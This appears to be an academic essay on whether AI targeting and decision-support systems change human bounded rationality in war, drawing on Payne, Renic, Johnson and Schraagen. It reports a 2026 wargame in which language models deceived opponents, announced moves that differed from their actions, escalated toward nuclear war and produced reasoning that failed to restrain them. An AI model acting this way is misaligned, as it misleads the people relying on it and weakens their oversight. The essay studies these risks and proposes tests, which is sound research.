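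Human organisations copy errors too. Everyone who looked up the Minab school in the official target database saw the same wrong label, and a casualty limit applies one general's judgment to hundreds of strikes. Rival organisations can also share a mistake. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, recalls that both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in 2022.

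The formula shows why the difference is a matter of degree. A correlation of only 0.1, which people with the same training and database could easily have, raises the standard deviation from 7 to 69. Perfect copying raises it to 218. People usually fall short of perfect copying because some misread the rule, ignore it or know better.

The faster force also makes more decisions before anyone discovers a flaw. If a flaw affects one target in 100 and takes two weeks to discover, a force that strikes 10 targets a day will make one or two mistakes in that time, and a force that strikes 1,000 a day will make 140. But engineers can correct every copy of a program in one update, whereas an army may need years to change a habit. Copied error therefore seems to change only the form of bounded rationality, though the change is dangerous.

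### Errors that reviewers do not expect

Reviewers usually look for mistakes where they would make them. This works less well if a machine errs on different cases. Suppose an officer has 100 files and time to check only the 20 that look hardest to her. If a human analyst made 10 errors and 8 of them are in those 20 files, she has a chance to catch 8. If a program's 10 errors are scattered at random, only about 2 will be in the files she checks.

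Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy and psychology at King's College London, predicted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that military AI might make "radical, unexpected and altogether inhuman moves", as game-playing programs already did. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

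One result does look unlike human behaviour. In more than 600 choices, no model ever selected any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Human leaders do sometimes give way, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. But Payne ran no human players through the same crises, and players of a game have less reason to concede than leaders whose cities may be destroyed. He cites a 2024 study that compared language models, now old, with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive.

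Many of the models' mistakes in Payne's experiment resemble mistakes human leaders have made. Claude was well ahead one turn before a deadline, but it interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Gemini noted that its opponent's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real attack, but still predicted that no attack would come. GPT-5.2 mistook Claude's deliberate deception for poor self-control, apparently because it assumed that Claude reasoned the same way it did.

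Reviewers in human organisations also meet strange errors, for instance when they work with an ally whose staff follow different procedures, but they learn the pattern after a while. They could learn a program's pattern too if someone told them which outputs were wrong and the program stayed the same. In targeting, however, feedback is scarce, and the Pentagon plans to change models often. Because both obstacles come from how armed forces use the software, strange errors are so far weak evidence that machines change the character of bounded rationality.

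### Reasons that are hard to inspect

Payne called the inner logic of a neural network "something of a black box" in 2018. Renic adds that AI advice may in some cases be no more unreliable than human advice, but its faults can be harder to find and correct. An investigator can ask an analyst why she labelled a building a naval base, but can't get a comparable answer by inspecting millions of numerical weights.

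The language models in Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, but this reasoning often failed to predict or restrain what they did. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and made a strategic nuclear threat in the same turn. GPT-5.2 wrote that recognizing its own forecasting problems had not led it to correct them, then carried on as before. It also described a series of nuclear strikes as controlled and strictly limited.

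People are not transparent either. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people give confident explanations of their choices that leave out what influenced them. In organisations, secrecy and self-interest further obscure the reasons for decisions, as the anonymous accounts of Minab show. Reliance on unexplained calculations is also not new. *Warbots* (Salisbury, 2021) gives the early example of VRYAN, a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed in 1979 to warn of an American nuclear strike. It processed more than 40,000 measures, and by Salisbury's account officials relied on it without fully understanding how it reached its conclusions.

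Investigators can question a person under oath, compare her account with a colleague's, and punish her for lying, but they can't have her make the decision again without knowing the result of the strike. They can rerun a program with one document removed if staff kept the exact version and its input. With good records, a program's decision might be easier to investigate than a person's, so the fact that a program's reasons are hidden does not show that machines change the character of bounded rationality.

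### No stake and no hesitation

Payne's 2018 article contains the clearest argument for a change of character. Earlier weapons, even nuclear ones, left decisions about violence to "evolved, embodied and encultured human minds". AI does not, and Payne thinks this may make it more revolutionary than nuclear weapons. The publisher's summary of his book from the same year, *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, makes the stronger claim that AI transforms the nature of war. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Payne thinks that even an artificial general intelligence would lack the evolutionary background to decide as people do.

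Payne also drew two predictions from this difference, and both now look doubtful. The first was that AIs "don't readily fudge, satisfice or understand the notion of 'good enough'". That may describe the goal engineers give a program, but planning software routinely accepts a good enough answer when time runs out. The second was that AI would lack the human habit of gambling more when losing.

Something very like that habit appeared in Payne's own experiment. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing in the games without a deadline to the threshold of strategic nuclear war in those with one. If deadlines made no difference and the six wins were spread at random over the twelve games, all six would fall in games with a deadline only about 3% of the time. Payne acknowledges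 that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have mattered.

Gambling before a deadline does not prove that the model feared losing, because a desperate move makes sense for a player who is about to lose if every defeat counts the same. The deadline changed what the models could gain by waiting. It did not leave them short of computing time, since they followed the same steps on every turn in both kinds of game. The experiment therefore shows that machines can behave like frightened people, but it does not show why they do.

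Johnson and Renic are more concerned with what a machine lacks when it harms someone. Johnson argues that engineers cannot encode empathy, compassion and mercy in a program's objective. Renic, who writes about decisions to go to war rather than targeting, fears that AI will lead officials to treat moral and political questions as technical ones. Whether a war can succeed depends on what counts as success, and a forecast can't determine what should count. He wants decision-makers to keep some "slack", meaning time to deliberate that an efficient system would remove.

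Renic acknowledges that revenge, fear and frustration have started reckless wars, and that people are biased towards action. Goalkeepers, for example, dive at a penalty when standing still might serve them better. A decision-maker without feelings lacks mercy, but it also lacks hatred and the other emotions that distort human judgment. One of the officers who described Lavender trusted it more than a grieving soldier for this reason.

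Organisations can leave people with little personal stake in the targeting decisions they contribute to. An analyst thousands of kilometres from the target risks nothing if she mislabels a house, and may never learn that she did. Human hesitation also often fails to prevent errors, as when the intelligence officer's doubts about the Belgrade target did not stop the strike.

Until now, every chain of command consisted of people who could balk. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning that five American missiles were on their way, and reported it as a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. A program could apply that rule if someone had thought to write it, but nobody had, which is why Petrov's hesitation was valuable. Under bounded rationality, a decision-maker's list of possible outcomes is always incomplete,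 and unease is one way people notice that something is missing from it.

Machines can also be made to stop. Engineers can have a program flag any image that differs greatly from its training data, and language models already refuse some requests. It is not yet known whether such refusals would cover cases that nobody foresaw. Losing the ability to balk at those cases is the best candidate for a change in the character of bounded rationality. But adding software to the chain does not by itself cause that loss, because an AI-DSS leaves a person at the end. She loses the ability to balk when she has only seconds for each file, or when the program has already discarded the options that would have troubled her.

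### Schraagen's bounded autonomy

Jan Maarten Schraagen, a Dutch researcher on how people work with machines, takes a position between the two in *Bounded Autonomy*. He argues that machines have only bounded autonomy, just as people have only bounded rationality. A fully autonomous agent could survive in its environment, work without help and set its own goals. Real systems do each of these only in part, and they act on a simplified model of their surroundings, as Simon said people do.

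Schraagen distinguishes platform autonomy, what a weapon system can do by itself after activation, from mission autonomy, what it should do and within which constraints. He assigns the mission to people, usually hundreds of them, who design and test the system, choose the targets and set the conditions. Blaming the last operator for a bad strike would be like blaming a nurse for a medication error that the hospital's procedures made likely.

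On this view, the machine's limits are partly new because people set them on purpose, but the decision remains human. This describes Lavender fairly well, since people controlled its training examples and threshold. It also explains why looking for the single moment when "the machine decided" is often futile.

The position's weakness is that boundaries protect only against what people foresaw. A rule that limits strikes to buildings with a military label would have permitted the strike on the school in Minab. An AI-DSS can also influence the people who are supposed to set its boundaries. Johnson cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people when it selects what they see without disclosing what it left out. If the commander's understanding of the mission comes from the system's summaries, the commander and the system partly set each other's limits.

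It is also unclear who in the organisation should be responsible for the boundaries. Perrow, whose work on tightly coupled systems Johnson uses, saw a dilemma when such systems also have many interacting parts, because people on the spot need to handle the complexity but the speed requires central control. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies that use AI to face both pressures, with routine judgments moving up to headquarters and unusual ones moving down to junior personnel, who will need to understand local politics and the software.

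### Which arguments survive more capable systems

Salisbury and Johnson were describing much weaker machines. Salisbury, reviewing another of Payne's books, wrote in 2021 that AI could not strategise, and that a program for chess would be useless for Go. The models in Payne's 2026 experiment were general-purpose language models, and they planned over many turns, built reputations and deceived their opponents. Machines are therefore no longer confined to narrow tasks, though this doesn't make them good strategists, since one of the models lost two thirds of its games. Johnson's description of military algorithms as "static, pre-defined, and isolated" is also out of date.

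Schraagen compared predictions about autonomous weapons with failed promises about self-driving cars, and suggested that the technology might never arrive. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities, but his underlying point, that a demonstration in good conditions proves little about bad ones, still holds. An army may have to fight in a snowstorm that would let a taxi company withdraw its cars.

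It is less clear whether Hunter and Bowen's argument applies to language models. They aimed it at "narrow AI", but language models also learn by generalising from data. Still, how a system learned need not determine what it can do afterwards. In the MA-Bench tests of military planning, language models supplied about a third of the required points that a reader had to infer. If machines differed strictly in kind from people, that share should be closer to zero, unless the models could reach these points by matching familiar patterns. The models did much better on points stated outright, but there are no human scores to show whether people have the same gap.

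Other arguments do not depend on the machine being weak. A better program still has no access to information that nobody recorded, and the enemy can still change the problem after a program has learned to solve it, as Goldfarb and Lindsay warn. Part of Parnas's objection also still applies, because nobody can rehearse an actual war with a particular enemy. Someone must still decide what a victory or a civilian life is worth, though a capable model might come to influence that decision too.

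Copied error could become more serious as systems improve. If one model is clearly better than its rivals, every headquarters has a reason to use it, and people have less reason to keep practising a second method. Errors would become rarer, but more headquarters would make the same ones.

Payne's argument about embodied minds would hold however capable machines became, because better test scores would not give a machine a body or a childhood. The argument is hard to use for the same reason. If a machine without human feelings made the same choices as a careful officer in every situation, including unforeseen ones, the difference between them might matter morally but would not appear in the record of errors.

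### Observations that would favour one answer

An experiment could compare human and machine errors by having officers and a program judge the same files, with the same deadline and no access to each other's answers. If stronger models increasingly fail only where the file itself is misleading and people fail too, that would suggest that machines change only the form of bounded rationality. A stable group of errors that people almost never make would suggest a change in its character, especially if those errors persisted across generations of models.

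Researchers could also test whether reviewers learn to expect a program's mistakes. One group would review a program's work and another the work of human analysts, and both would get quick feedback. If the first group catches as large a share of errors as the second after some months, training can teach reviewers to catch a program's strange errors. If the first group still catches a smaller share, even though the program hasn't changed, reviewing a program's work is a different task from reviewing a colleague's.

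Payne's crises should be run with human players under the same rules and deadlines. If people, like the models, refused every concession, the game probably caused the pattern. If they often conceded, researchers could change the models' instructions and training to see whether the difference went away.

Hesitation is the hardest to test, because the test has to include something the program's designers did not prepare it for. An exercise could use files that pass every written check but would each give a decent person a different reason to stop. Independent officers would write the files, and the program's developers would not see them beforehand. A program that stopped at none of 60 such files would probably miss more than 95% of them in general. If officers working at a normal pace stopped at many, replacing them with the program would remove a real safeguard. If officers working at wartime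 speed also stopped at almost none, the safeguard would have been lost before the program replaced anyone.
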